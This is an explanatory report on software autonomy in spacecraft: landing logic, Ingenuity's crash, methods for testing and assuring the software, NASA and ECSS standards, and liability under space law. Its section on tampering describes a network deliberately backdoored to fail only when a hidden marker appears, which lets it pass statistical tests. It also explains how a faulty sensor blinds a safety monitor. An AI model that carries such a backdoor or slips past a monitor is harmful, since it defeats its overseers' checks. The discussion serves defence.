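The calculated and actual altitudes fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. After 125 seconds, the software calculates that the lander is on the ground when it is still 3,000 m up.

A limit of 3,500 m would accept the correct readings, but it would also accept those from a faulty altimeter that reads 3,000 m too high over level ground. The software would still be waiting for a calculated altitude of 1,500 m to start braking when the lander hit the ground at 60 m per second. The 500 m limit would have rejected the faulty readings, and the lander could have descended using the inertial estimate.

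Even smaller errors force the lander to brake harder. If the altimeter reads 500 m too high until braking begins and then recovers, the lander has only 1,000 m left to stop and must slow down at 1.8 m per second squared instead of 1.2. If its engines can slow it by at most 2 m per second squared, it needs 900 m to stop, so it can recover from an error of up to 600 m. A limit above 600 m therefore allows errors that could destroy the lander, but any limit below 3,000 m rejects the correct readings after the cliff, so no single limit prevents both problems.

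One solution is to predict the drop from a stored terrain map. The expected altitude after the cliff would then be 8,940 m, and the correct reading would fall within the 500 m limit. The software must allow for uncertainty about when the lander will cross the edge. If the lander is moving sideways at 500 m per second and its position is uncertain by 1 km, the drop could come two seconds early or late.

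Without a map, the software could accept a new altitude after ten consistent readings. At one reading a second, the lander would descend 600 m before the software accepted the new altitude, which is harmless at 6,000 m but dangerous near the ground. An altimeter with a constant error would also pass this test, so the lander would need a second instrument to detect the error.

### Ingenuity's last flight

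The Mars helicopter Ingenuity tracked its motion with inertial sensors and visual odometry from a downward-facing camera. On its sixth flight, in May 2021, a navigation fault made it tilt back and forth by more than 20 degrees, but it landed within 5 m of its target. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars helicopter lands safely after serious inflight anomaly* reports that a single lost image caused the fault.

Ingenuity's 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to 12 m. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the camera could not find enough surface features about 20 seconds after take-off. The helicopter was on the ground by 32 seconds. It most likely landed on the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways and tipped so suddenly that all four rotor blades broke.

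An error of 1 degree in the estimated tilt is enough to cause such sideways motion, because the software wrongly treats a small part of Mars's gravity as sideways acceleration. Over 12 seconds without corrections from the camera, this produces a speed error of almost 0.8 m per second.

The engineers had designed the system for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground, so their assumption was reasonable at first. It became unsafe when the helicopter entered a region of steep, nearly featureless ripples, the kind of surface on which a rover's visual odometry can also fail. Detecting the lack of features in mid-air would have helped little, because the helicopter still had to land. A terrain check before take-off might have kept it out of the ripples, but once it was there, the only sure way to avoid the risk was to stay on the ground.

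JPL's explanation is less certain than those for the other three accidents because more than one scenario fits the data. According to SpaceNews, the helicopter's former chief pilot, Håvard Grip, attributed the crash to poor navigation over bland terrain, "possibly in combination with high local slopes".

### Dragonfly at Titan

NASA's Dragonfly, a nuclear-powered aircraft with eight rotors, is to explore Saturn's moon Titan. Each flight is to last about half an hour, much less than a signal takes to reach Earth, so the flight will end before controllers learn that it has begun.

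When Dragonfly arrives at Titan, it must decide by itself when to leave its protective shell, then start flying in mid-air and choose a place to land. It won't have a detailed hazard map like Perseverance's, because the Cassini probe's radar images of Titan show only features hundreds of metres wide. Instead, Dragonfly is to measure the ground with a laser and look for a level spot.

People can help choose Dragonfly's later landing sites. The craft can fly over a possible site, photograph it and return to ground already known to be safe, so the team can study the pictures before sending it to the new site. During a flight, the software must still track the craft's position, correct for wind and decide whether to continue, turn back or land early. The first landing area lies among dunes, where the software could again have trouble finding enough features to follow.

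NASA confirmed the mission in April 2024, with launch planned for July 2028 and arrival in 2034.

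## Testing autonomy before and after launch

The 2005 DART spacecraft and ispace's first lander both failed under conditions that their simulations had left out. Tests give engineers reason to trust software only under the conditions tested, so they combine several kinds of evidence and give the software authority gradually.

### The order of proof

Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe a "trust gap". Engineers have not tested AI-based control enough to trust it, and they do not trust it enough to give it many chances to fly. The way out is a series of small steps, each of which risks only a little more than the one before:

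| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Define permitted conditions and forbidden outcomes | What the tests must cover and what counts as failure | Whether anyone forgot a situation |
| Analyse hazards | How a wrong output could affect the rest of the spacecraft | How often this will happen |
| Simulate | Behaviour in thousands of varied situations | Effects missing from the simulation |
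| Test on flight hardware | Whether the software is fast enough and works with real sensors and motors | The effects of years in space |
| Inject faults | The response to failures that engineers thought of | The response to any others |
| Run in shadow mode | How the software's choices compare with those of the working system | Where a series of its own choices would lead, a gap in AstroForge's plan |
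| Grant limited authority | Whether it works in flight within tight limits | Behaviour beyond those limits |
| Widen the authority | Performance over longer periods and in harder conditions | Rare failures, unless there are very many trials |
| Keep a way back | In rehearsal, whether people can take over or restore the old software | Whether they would notice trouble in time |

Test conditions must be defined carefully because an average score can hide poor performance in some of them. Suppose a hazard detector gets 990 of 1,000 test images right, and all ten mistakes are among the 50 images taken in low light. Its accuracy is 99% overall but only 80% in low light. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) therefore recommends testing such groups separately.

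For hazard analysis, the handbook lists ways a learned component can fail. It may not run, may give a wrong result, or may give a result at the wrong time. It may also receive too much data, too little, or values outside the expected range. Engineers trace the effects of each failure through the rest of the spacecraft, which doesn't require knowing how the network works inside.

Simulations and hardware tests need a closed loop, in which the software's commands change the readings it receives next. Hobbs and colleagues point out that traditional tests often play back recorded data instead. If the software turns the satellite the wrong way, the next recorded reading still shows it turning the right way, so testers don't see the error grow. In their own tests, a flight processor first controlled a simulated satellite and later drove real reaction wheels. Laboratories can also use moving robots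 in place of satellites. At a scale of 1 to 1,000, an error of 1 cm in the robot's position represents 10 m in space, which makes this a severe test of how much noise the software can tolerate.

In fault injection, engineers cause failures on purpose. ECSS suggests flipping bits in a neural network's stored weights, as radiation might. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit changes a weight of 0.5 by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

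Published fault tests are often limited. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet added faulty sensors or motors to their hardware tests. When He and Xu gave their image-analysing agent an unsupported file and, separately, a pair of images with one missing, it reported both errors and still analysed the remaining image. They did not establish whether it could recover from a stalled program or a restart.

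Attitude control is often the first function that an autonomous system is given authority over in flight. Hobbs and colleagues point to its lower risk and relative simplicity, since it involves controlling three kinds of rotation instead of six kinds of movement.

### How many trials are enough

If software fails in a share p of all trials, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this chance drops to 5%, n successes without a failure support a failure rate below p at 95% confidence. For small p, this requires:

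n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed | Testing time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | 7.5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 10 months |

If one trial fails, the team needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support the same claim. Fixing the fault changes the software, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero.

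Recent tests are far from such numbers. In 2025, all 15 manoeuvres with InnoCube's retrained network succeeded, which supports a failure rate below 18% by the exact formula. He and Xu's agent completed each of two tasks 20 times out of 20, which gives a limit of 14% per task. Both limits are too optimistic because the trials were not independent. Six of InnoCube's manoeuvres were the same turn, and He and Xu used the same images every time.

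Simulation can provide 30,000 trials, but they are not independent either. Hobbs and colleagues note that a trained control network typically gives the same output for the same input. Running one simulation 30,000 times from the same starting point therefore amounts to a single trial. Varying the starting point helps, but every run still shares the simulation's assumptions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulation omits an effect that would make the software fail on one flight in ten. This adds a failure risk of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which more runs cannot reduce.

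A simulation may also have the wrong mix of conditions. Suppose a rover's software fails in 10% of drives with a dusty camera and never otherwise. If 1% of the simulated drives include dust, the simulated failure rate is 1 in 1,000. On a mission where the camera is dusty in half the drives, the rate is 1 in 20. The problem is worse when a neural network was trained in the same simulator used to test it, as Astrobee's was.

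Engineers can find rare failures in fewer simulation runs by searching for them instead of testing at random. ECSS mentions one such method, subset simulation, which is still under research for machine learning. Engineers run 1,000 trials, keep the tenth that came closest to failing and generate the next 1,000 near those. If a tenth of the fourth batch fails after three rounds of selection, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, from only 4,000 trials, though the accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

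### Run-time assurance

Since tests cannot rule out every rare failure, a second line of defence is run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches to a trusted controller, as happened during Astrobee's first docking attempt. Suppose a neural network is flying a free-flyer towards a keep-out zone at 0.1 m per second. The robot can brake at 0.01 m per second squared, and half a second passes before braking begins. The distance it needs to stop is:

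v × t + v² / (2a) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1² / (2 × 0.01) = 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 m

The monitor must therefore start braking the robot at least 0.55 m before the boundary. At twice the speed, it must start 2.1 m before, so it has to recalculate the distance as the robot moves. Engineers need to show only that the monitor and the braking work, whatever the network does.

This method is known as switching. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), on a programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, contrasts it with an optimisation filter, which changes the network's command as little as safety allows. The filter uses a barrier function, h, to measure the remaining margin. For the free-flyer, at a distance d from the boundary and ignoring the reaction delay, a suitable function is:

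h = d − v² / (2a)

The robot can still stop in time as long as h is zero or more. The filter lets h shrink only in proportion to its size, for example by at most a tenth of its value per second. A robot moving at 0.1 m per second may then coast but not speed up when it is 1.5 m from the boundary. At the same speed, it must brake at half strength at 1 m and at full strength at 0.5 m. The filter slows the robot gradually and lets the network keep working, whereas a switch would leave the network in control until the last moment and then take over completely.

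Faulty sensing defeats both methods. If the free-flyer is 20 cm closer to the boundary than estimated, the monitor starts braking only 0.35 m from it. The robot crosses the boundary at about 6 cm per second and stops 20 cm inside the keep-out zone. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 20 cm, they can add 20 cm to the stopping distance and set the monitor to brake at 0.75 m. But if the estimate freezes at 2 m, the monitor never brakes. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor, or at least a check that the measured position changes while the robot is moving. Hitomi and the 2005 DART spacecraft both lacked such an independent check.

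Stopping is not a safe fallback during a landing, because a lander falls if it turns off its engines and runs out of fuel if it hovers. Each second of hovering above the Moon uses up 1.6 m/s of the lander's remaining capacity to change speed, so a reserve of 100 m/s lasts about a minute.

During a landing, the fallback has to be another way to land. In an ECSS example, a machine-learning model estimates a lander's height above the Moon, which determines when the engines fire. The lander wastes fuel if they fire too early and crashes if they fire too late. ECSS suggests running a less precise conventional algorithm in parallel. If the two estimates disagree, the software checks how closely the current readings resemble the training data and chooses which estimate to follow. A variant gives the conventional algorithm more weight as the lander descends.

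Stopping can also be dangerous beside a tumbling satellite, whose solar panels may swing into a spacecraft that holds still. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (2026), Meinert, Stadler and colleagues simulated a robotic spacecraft with 13 degrees of freedom that catches such a satellite. Separate filters corrected its movement, its attitude and its robotic arm, and each filter took account of the corrections made before it. The filters kept the spacecraft inside a cone-shaped approach corridor and the arm away from the spacecraft's own body. Meinert and colleagues report that the spacecraft operated safely with the satellite tumbling at various rates, so far only in simulation.

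Hobbs and colleagues add an AI watchdog, which checks activity inside the network for signs that its performance is about to decline. This could give an earlier warning than a limit on position. However, ECSS advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". Learned components can share a weakness, for example if they were trained on the same data. The watchdog is compatible with this advice if it only gives warnings and conventional limits remain the last safeguard.

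### Formal verification, statistics and expert review

Formal verification proves mathematically that software has a given property. For example, one unit of a neural network might calculate 2x − y and replace negative results with zero. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 0 and 2. This proof covers every input in that range, which no number of trials could do. Software can work out such limits for each layer in turn, ending with limits on the whole network's commands.

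These limits become too loose. For example, if a network subtracts the outputs of two identical units with the same inputs, the result is always zero, but a program that gives each unit separate limits finds only that it lies between −2 and 2. More exact methods track which units are at zero, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of units. Hobbs and colleagues give 2 to 6 layers of 32 to 512 units as typical for a control network. Even the smallest such network has 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion. Verification programs can rule out many without checking each one, but ECSS warns that proofs are already difficult for shallow networks and may need more computing than the training did. Hobbs and colleagues consider such methods impractical for complex spacecraft control.

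Statistical testing works for networks of any size and can include the sensors and motors, but it gives only a failure rate, which applies only to the conditions tested. A proof holds for every input in the range it covers, but it may leave out the sensors.

Expert review does not measure how often a system fails, and nobody can predict a large network's behaviour by reading its weights. But experts can notice what the proofs and tests do not cover, as JPL's rover drivers did when they corrected Claude's route.

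The methods work best on different parts of a system. Proofs suit the monitor and the limits on commands because both are simple. Proofs are also useful for the conventional code around a network, as the Remote Agent's timing error showed. Statistical tests are best for measuring the network's performance. Experts should concentrate on the permitted conditions, the training data and the list of hazards.

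### What the standards require

NASA's binding software rules also apply to AI. The requirements (NASA, 2022), which run until March 2027, use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. Safety-critical software must start in a known safe state, detect unintended changes in memory and respond to problems in time to prevent harm. No single software event may trigger a known hazard. Projects must also validate the software on its target computer or in a high-fidelity simulation. They can obtain exemptions but must record the reasons and the risk.

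Tests of safety-critical code must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "stop if the boundary is near or the sensor has failed", three tests are enough: one with only the boundary near, one with only the sensor failed, and one with neither. This requirement suits neural networks badly because they consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so a few inputs could run all of a network's code and still reveal little about its behaviour with other inputs. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* accepts that traditional code coverage does not apply and calls instead for evidence that each component of the network affects the output.

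The same guidance recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the responsible authority has approved a safety case, a documented argument that the hazards are under control. It states that there is no provable way yet to certify AI for such roles, but a project may still use AI there if it can justify its plan for training and testing and explain whether anything else checks the AI's actions. NASA (2026) calls the handbook that contains this guidance its authoritative source on software assurance, but the recommendations are not binding.

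In Europe, the revised ECSS software standard (2025) covers development, operations and maintenance, though each project decides how much of it to adopt. According to the ECSS machine learning handbook, published five months earlier, ECSS's quality requirements suit deterministic programs and cannot be used to approve machine learning for critical applications. The handbook's own recommendations, including those on hazard analysis, bit-flip tests and safety cages, are only advisory.

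The handbook also excludes software in criticality category A, whose failure could kill people or destroy the system because nothing else is in place to prevent that. With a backup, the main software can drop to category B, which the handbook covers, but a backup that is itself software belongs to category A. Under this advice, a neural network could serve as the main software but not as its final backup.

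An ESA project aims to extend the handbook with verification methods for fault detection, image-based navigation and Earth observation. The ECSS document tree (2025) lists a separate standard for machine learning software, which could turn some of the handbook's advice into requirements.

### Updates and retraining after launch

Test results apply only to the version tested, and even a small update can be dangerous, as Hitomi's thruster settings showed. After an update, the team has to repeat the affected tests and prepare a way to restore the old version. It can keep that version in protected memory while running the new one on trial. A timer then restarts the computer with the old version if no confirmation arrives from Earth within, for instance, two contact windows. The timer must work independently of the new software, because a faulty update could otherwise disable it. NASA's AI guidance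 also advises projects to define rollback procedures and record which data, settings and tests belong to each version of a model.

Compressing a network to fit a flight computer can also change how well it performs. When Goetze and colleagues compressed their fault detector, its score fell from 0.927 to 0.888. ECSS recommends repeating the tests with the compressed network, including on the flight computer itself.

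A learned component can also become less accurate without any update. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because dust settles on a camera. In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes. For example, a motor current that once indicated a fault may become normal as a bearing wears. Retraining can correct both, but a network retrained on dusty images may become worse at interpreting clear ones.

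Retraining on board makes testing harder. If a satellite like the one used by Lupu and colleagues retrained its network every day, it would produce 365 versions a year. Even if a version got 300 out of 300 independent test images right, that would only support the claim that its error rate is below 1%. A cautious operator would stop the training, test the new version on stored images of old and new conditions, and run it in shadow mode before using it. ECSS advises projects that retrain continuously to design the safety cage for continuous retraining and to consider monitoring performance during operation.

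Ono and colleagues propose adaptable missions, which would depend much more on updates. They argue that fixed requirements fail when nobody knows the environment before launch. For example, InSight's heat probe did not reach its planned depth on Mars, probably because the soil held together less than expected. This weakens the first step in the order of proof, because a team cannot list every condition on an unknown world. The team can still forbid outcomes such as an empty battery or an antenna that points away from Earth for more than a day, whatever the spacecraft finds.

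### Tampering with commands and models

An attacker who can send valid commands does not need to find a weakness in the AI. A checksum reveals accidental damage to a file, but an attacker can alter the file and calculate a new checksum. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. A counter in each signed command lets the spacecraft reject an old command that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

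NASA's rules require protection against unauthorised access, tests of the security measures, and software requirements for recording signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins. In safety-critical and mission-critical software, an operator must take at least two independent actions to override a function, so a single false command should not be enough to turn off a monitor. In Europe, ESA (2022) reported that the draft revised software standard would gain a new section on security.

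Attackers could also target learned models by altering the training data, changing the finished weights or placing a misleading pattern in front of a camera. NASA's *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) lists the quality of training data among the most critical factors for AI. In its longer guidance, NASA recommends signing models and checking where data and components come from. A signature shows that nobody has changed a model since its developer signed it, but not whether the training data were already corrupt.

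Ordinary statistical tests offer little protection against a deliberate flaw. If an attacker has trained a network to fail only when a certain marker is visible, the network can pass 30,000 trials that don't include the marker. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply here because it assumes that the trials resemble actual use, and the attacker chooses when the marker appears. A conventional monitor can still block a dangerous command, whether caused by an attack, a bit flip or poor training, as long as the attacker cannot also falsify the monitor's sensor readings.

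## Who answers for damage

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972 apply when a spacecraft damages another country's property. Both hold a state liable, even if the spacecraft belonged to a private company and its own software selected the action that caused the damage.

### What the treaties require

By November 2024, 115 countries had ratified the Outer Space Treaty and 100 the Liability Convention, according to Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*. The treaty collection published by the United Nations (2002) contains both texts. Five articles matter most here:

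| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, VI | A state is responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise |
| Outer Space Treaty, VII | A launching State is liable for damage that the object does to other parties to the treaty |
| Outer Space Treaty, VIII | The state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and its owner still owns it in space |
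| Liability Convention, II | For damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, a launching State is liable whether or not anyone was at fault |
| Liability Convention, III | For damage to another state's space object elsewhere, a launching State is liable only for its own fault or that of persons for whom it is responsible |

A launching State is a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If a satellite has several launching States, a victim may claim the full compensation from any of them, and the state that pays can recover shares from the others.

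Neither treaty makes an exception for a spacecraft that acts without a command. The duty of "continuing supervision" in Article VI is harder to apply, because the article does not specify how closely a government must watch or whether it must be able to intervene. If AstroForge flies Autonomy-1 without a command receiver, the government that authorised the flight can still inspect the company and read the telemetry, but cannot have the spacecraft stopped. "Control" in Article VIII does not clearly forbid such a flight either, since it seems to mean legal authority rather than a radio link. The flight is probably not a breach in itself, but after an accident the government would find it harder to argue that it had taken care.

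The Convention defines damage as death, injury, or lost or damaged property. An operator whose satellite uses fuel to avoid someone else's probably has no claim under that definition, even though such manoeuvres are far more common than collisions.

### Cosmos 954 and the Iridium collision

By Li's count, states had made only one formal claim under the Convention by November 2024. Canada made it over Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered satellite that the Soviet Union launched on 18 September 1977. The satellite soon malfunctioned, fell out of orbit in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The clean-up lasted until October and cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed $6,041,174.70, which covered only the extra costs the accident had caused. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay about $3 million, half the claim and roughly a fifth of the full cost.

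Li takes the settlement as a sign that the Convention works. The case was easy, since the Soviet Union admitted that the satellite was its own and Canada did not have to prove fault, but the negotiations still took more than two years. Because the two governments settled, no tribunal ruled on Canada's argument that cleaning up counts as damage even when the debris has not hit anyone or anything of value.

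The best-known collision in orbit led to no formal claim. In February 2009, the working American satellite Iridium 33 hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one. To win compensation, the United States would have had to show that Russia was at fault, perhaps for leaving a dead satellite in a busy orbit. Russia could have replied that only Iridium 33 was able to change course. Russia was also a launching State of both satellites, because a Russian rocket had launched Iridium 33 from Baikonur in Kazakhstan. Article III covers damage by the object of "another launching State", and nobody has tested how it applies when one country is a launching State of both objects.

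### Two satellites that dodge into each other

In the earlier example, two satellites each climb 300 m to avoid the other and collide higher up, destroying both. Suppose satellite 1 belongs to a company in country A, which bought its launch from a site in country B, while satellite 2 belongs to a company in country C and was launched there. Such a collision is plausible. In *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, Ormsbee (2025) describes a close approach in 2021 between a Starlink satellite and one from the rival operator OneWeb, which both companies' automated systems detected. Ormsbee sees it as evidence of a gap in the law.

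**Who launched them?** Country B is a launching State of satellite 1, and country C of satellite 2. Whether country A is also a launching State of satellite 1 is unclear, because the Convention refers to a state that "procures" a launch and here a company did. If country A counts, it and country B are both liable for any fault of the company. If it does not, the owner of satellite 2 may have nobody to claim from under the Convention, because country B could argue that it answers only for persons for whom it is responsible, and that the company is country A's responsibility. A similar gap, also unrelated to AI, arises when a company sells a satellite in orbit to a buyer whose country had no part in the launch.

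Article III refers to the fault of a state or of persons, so software cannot be at fault. The claimant has to find a human failure behind the manoeuvre, for example in the design, the tests, the settings or the decision to let the satellite move without coordination. Past accidents suggest that this is often possible. Hitomi's untested thruster settings and the uninstalled bug fix on the 2005 DART spacecraft were human failures. DART and the satellite it hit were both American, so no other state could claim, but a foreign owner of that satellite would have had a strong argument.

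The Convention does not define fault, however. Li explains that the drafters deliberately left out a standard of care because they thought accidents in space were unlikely and did not want to delay the treaty over a definition.

**Could a threshold be a fault?** Suppose the company in country A moves its satellites only when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, as many operators do. For a single satellite, common practice is a fair defence. But if a large fleet ignores 1,000 conjunctions a year that fall just below the threshold, the chance of at least one collision is:

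1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With Starlink's threshold of 3 in 10 million, the same calculation gives 0.03%. A claimant could argue that a threshold suitable for one satellite is careless for thousands. The operator could answer that a lower threshold means more manoeuvres, any of which may surprise somebody else. The argument would not matter in this collision, because both satellites did move and the failure was in their coordination.

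**Could silence be a fault?** No treaty requires operators to publish trajectories, but Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" to the interests of others, and to consult them before an activity that they have reason to believe would cause potentially harmful interference. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines that it must have known were in its waters. An operator that hides a manoeuvre similarly withholds information that others need to stay safe. The analogy is limited, because Albania knew of a specific danger in its own territory, while the operator may not know that anyone is in the way.

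The claimant would also have to show that sharing would have helped, which is difficult if satellite 1 changed course after the other company's last screening.

**What evidence does the software leave?** The satellites themselves are gone, so the claimant depends on records elsewhere:

| Record | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and manoeuvre plans | What the software calculated and did | Anything stored after the last contact window is lost |
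| Warning messages on the ground | What each company knew, and when | Each company holds its own |
| Software versions, settings and test reports | Whether the team tested for this situation | A network retrained in orbit may have no copy on Earth |
| Independent tracking data | Which satellite moved, and when | It does not reveal why |
| A rerun of the software on the ground | Whether the design or a hardware fault caused the manoeuvre | It needs exactly the same inputs |

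Gabriele Redigonda, a contributor to *Space Liability* by Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, suggests using tracking data as evidence of whether operators followed agreed rules. The data would help most in showing who moved. To show why they moved, the claimant needs the other company's files, and the Convention does not require operators to keep them or hand them over.

If a fragment then destroys a third satellite, worth $50 million and belonging to country D, Article IV of the Convention applies. Country D can claim the full amount from either side if either was at fault. If country A counts as a launching State and its side was 70% to blame, that side ends up paying $35 million and country C $15 million. If nobody can establish the shares, each side pays $25 million. This equal split applies when opaque software makes it impossible to divide the blame, but only after someone has proved that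 at least one side was at fault.

### Debris that falls on a house

Suppose instead that satellite 1 ends its mission by lowering its orbit automatically. The software starts the descent at the wrong time, and a fuel tank falls through the roof of a house in country D. The claimant now has to prove only that the tank came from satellite 1 and did the damage. Careful testing is no defence, and neither is the lack of human involvement in the software's decision. A launching State can escape liability only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence, and only if the launching State's own activities complied with international law.

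Country B is liable too, simply because the rocket took off from its territory. Li considers it unfair to hold a state liable for autonomous actions it could not control. Country B can protect itself beforehand, since the Convention allows joint launching States to agree on how to divide the cost. The victim can still recover the full amount from either state.

The owner of the house cannot file the claim. It goes through these steps:

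1. A state takes up the case. The owner's state of nationality has the first chance, then the state where the damage happened, then the state where the owner permanently lives.
2. That state presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within one year of the damage or of identifying the launching State.
3. If the two governments have not settled a year after the claimant has submitted its documents, either can ask for a Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member, and together they choose a chair.
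4. The Commission decides within a year, unless it needs longer. Its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Otherwise they must merely consider it in good faith.

A claim that used all these periods would take more than three years. The owner could sue in the courts of a launching State instead, but no State may bring a claim under the Convention for the same damage while that case is under way. Compensation has no upper limit and should restore the situation that would have existed without the accident.

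The Convention also does not cover country B's liability to its own citizens, so an owner who is a citizen of country B has to rely on national law. A foreigner living next door could still get help from their own government.

### Whether autonomy opens a liability gap

Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021), in *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, argue that the loss of human control puts the existing rules under strain and could open a liability gap, meaning damage for which nobody is liable. They do not expect one on the ground. In a passage that Li quotes, they write that states are absolutely liable there whatever the autonomy of the object. The gap concerns damage in space, where Article III requires fault. A version of the argument runs as follows:

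1. A person is usually at fault only for failing to prevent harm that they could have foreseen.
2. A system that learns may behave in ways that its designers did not foresee, as Bratu and Freeland (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Space Liability and Regulation for the Future*, point out.
3. If everyone involved took reasonable care, nobody was at fault.
4. The victim therefore receives nothing.

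Li adds that a state could use autonomy as an excuse, by arguing that it breached no duty because the software made the decision.

The usual reply is that states remain responsible for their operators whatever the software does. Article VI covers all national activities, whether or not a person is in control. In *Space Liability*, Lulu Makapela likewise stresses that the state remains responsible whether a government or a private company owns the object. This answers Li's excuse fairly well, because the state authorised a company to fly that software, but it does not fully answer the original argument. A government can be responsible for a company that did nothing wrong, and Article III would still require fault. Li also notes that Article VI, unlike the Convention, has no claims procedure.

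The gap argument is weakest on foresight. A neural network's operator can foresee that it will sometimes make mistakes and can limit the consequences without needing to predict the exact mistake, as the InnoCube team did with its Safety Cage. Flying a learned controller near other satellites without such a monitor could be a fault in itself.

In some accidents, a well-tested network and an independent monitor would still both fail despite good coordination, and the victim would get nothing. The same is true today if a properly made valve bursts and pushes a satellite into another one. The states that drafted Article III accepted this result for ordinary machines, so AI mostly extends an existing gap.

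The argument is stronger as a point about proof. If a network contains millions of weights and its owner holds the records, a victim may be unable to prove a real fault. That is a good reason to demand better records, but a weaker one for changing the definition of fault.

Li goes further than Bratu and colleagues and also questions absolute liability for damage on the ground. Li thinks the rule made sense when governments controlled their spacecraft directly and only they knew what had gone wrong, but that both reasons are weaker now that AI makes decisions by itself and companies publish more about their technology. Neither point is convincing. Cosmos 954, a standard example of what absolute liability is for, was out of control when it fell. Li also writes that AI decisions can be hard to decipher, which would make a fault harder for a homeowner to prove, however much companies publish.

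### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it could achieve | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the Convention | New liable parties or a definition of fault | A majority of its parties | Slow, and binding only on states that accept |
| A standard of care for AI | A measure of fault | States, or a Claims Commission in a real case | No agreed text |
| Technical standards | Detailed tests and safeguards to compare an operator with | Standards bodies and the missions that adopt them | Often advisory |
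| National licensing | Conditions that apply before launch | A single government | Companies may choose a lenient country |
| Insurance | Money to pay victims | Operators and insurers, or a government that requires it | Limited sums, and no answer on fault |

Li proposes three amendments. The first would extend the term "launching State" to states that procure or control the AI and to private companies. This might be fairer to country B, but a state already owes a homeowner the whole sum. The second would make a state absolutely liable for damage an AI-controlled object causes on the ground only if nobody had properly certified the AI. Otherwise, the victim would have to prove fault. Homeowners would be worse off, though Li would keep the present rule until accepted certification standards exist. The third would define standards of care, with stricter requirements for more autonomous systems.

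This last proposal addresses the real weakness of Article III. However, the standard should also depend on what the spacecraft can hit, because the level of autonomy is a crude measure of danger. AEGIS chooses which rocks to study on Mars and can do little harm to anyone else, whereas Hitomi destroyed itself by following conventional rules.

Amending the Convention would take years. At least 51 of its 100 parties would have to accept an amendment, and it would bind only those that did. If country C accepted it and country A did not, the old text would normally still govern a collision between their satellites.

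States could develop a standard of care without amending any treaty. Redigonda suggests measuring fault against voluntary norms such as the United Nations guidelines of 2019 on the long-term sustainability of space activities. If enough states followed these norms and came to regard them as obligatory, they could become customary law. Technical standards could supply the details. The ECSS handbook on machine learning, for instance, recommends safety cages, and an operator that ignored this advice without a good reason would find that decision hard to defend. But a Claims Commission would be free to disagree, and following a standard would not prove that an operator had taken enough care in unusual conditions.

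A government can act faster through its licences. Bratu and Freeland describe several national laws. The Netherlands requires liability insurance before it grants a licence, and if the Dutch state has to pay for damage, it can recover up to the insured sum from the operator. If an operator insured for €60 million caused €200 million of damage, the state would have to pay the remaining €140 million. Indonesia also requires private operators to insure themselves against damage to others. Australia's 2018 law limits compensation above the insured amount to $3 billion. These provisions concern space activities in general, not AI, but they give governments a strong financial reason to ask what the software may do alone.

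Liability insurance pays only if the operator is liable, so it does not help a satellite owner who cannot prove fault. The owner could instead insure its own satellite and be paid no matter who caused the collision. This solves much of the problem for the victim, but it also moves the cost of a company's carelessness with software to other satellite owners, unless the insurer can recover the money from that company.

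Licence conditions look like the most useful first step for dealing with damage in orbit. A government could require operators to share their trajectories, to store decision records and software versions on Earth, and to fly an independent monitor. If an operator broke one of these conditions, its fault would be much easier to show. But no country could make others adopt the same conditions, and one careless operator is enough to cause a collision.

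### Binding rules and proposals in late 2026

The two treaties bind the states that have joined them, and a national licence binds the operator that holds it. The United Nations guidelines are voluntary, and Li's amendments are one lawyer's suggestions. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which negotiates space law, works by consensus, so a single member can hold up a new text.

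The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025. It would replace differing national requirements with common rules on safety, resilience and environmental sustainability, and would also cover foreign operators that provide services in the EU. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt such a law before it becomes binding. The Commission's draft would apply from 2030, so it would not govern a collision in 2026.

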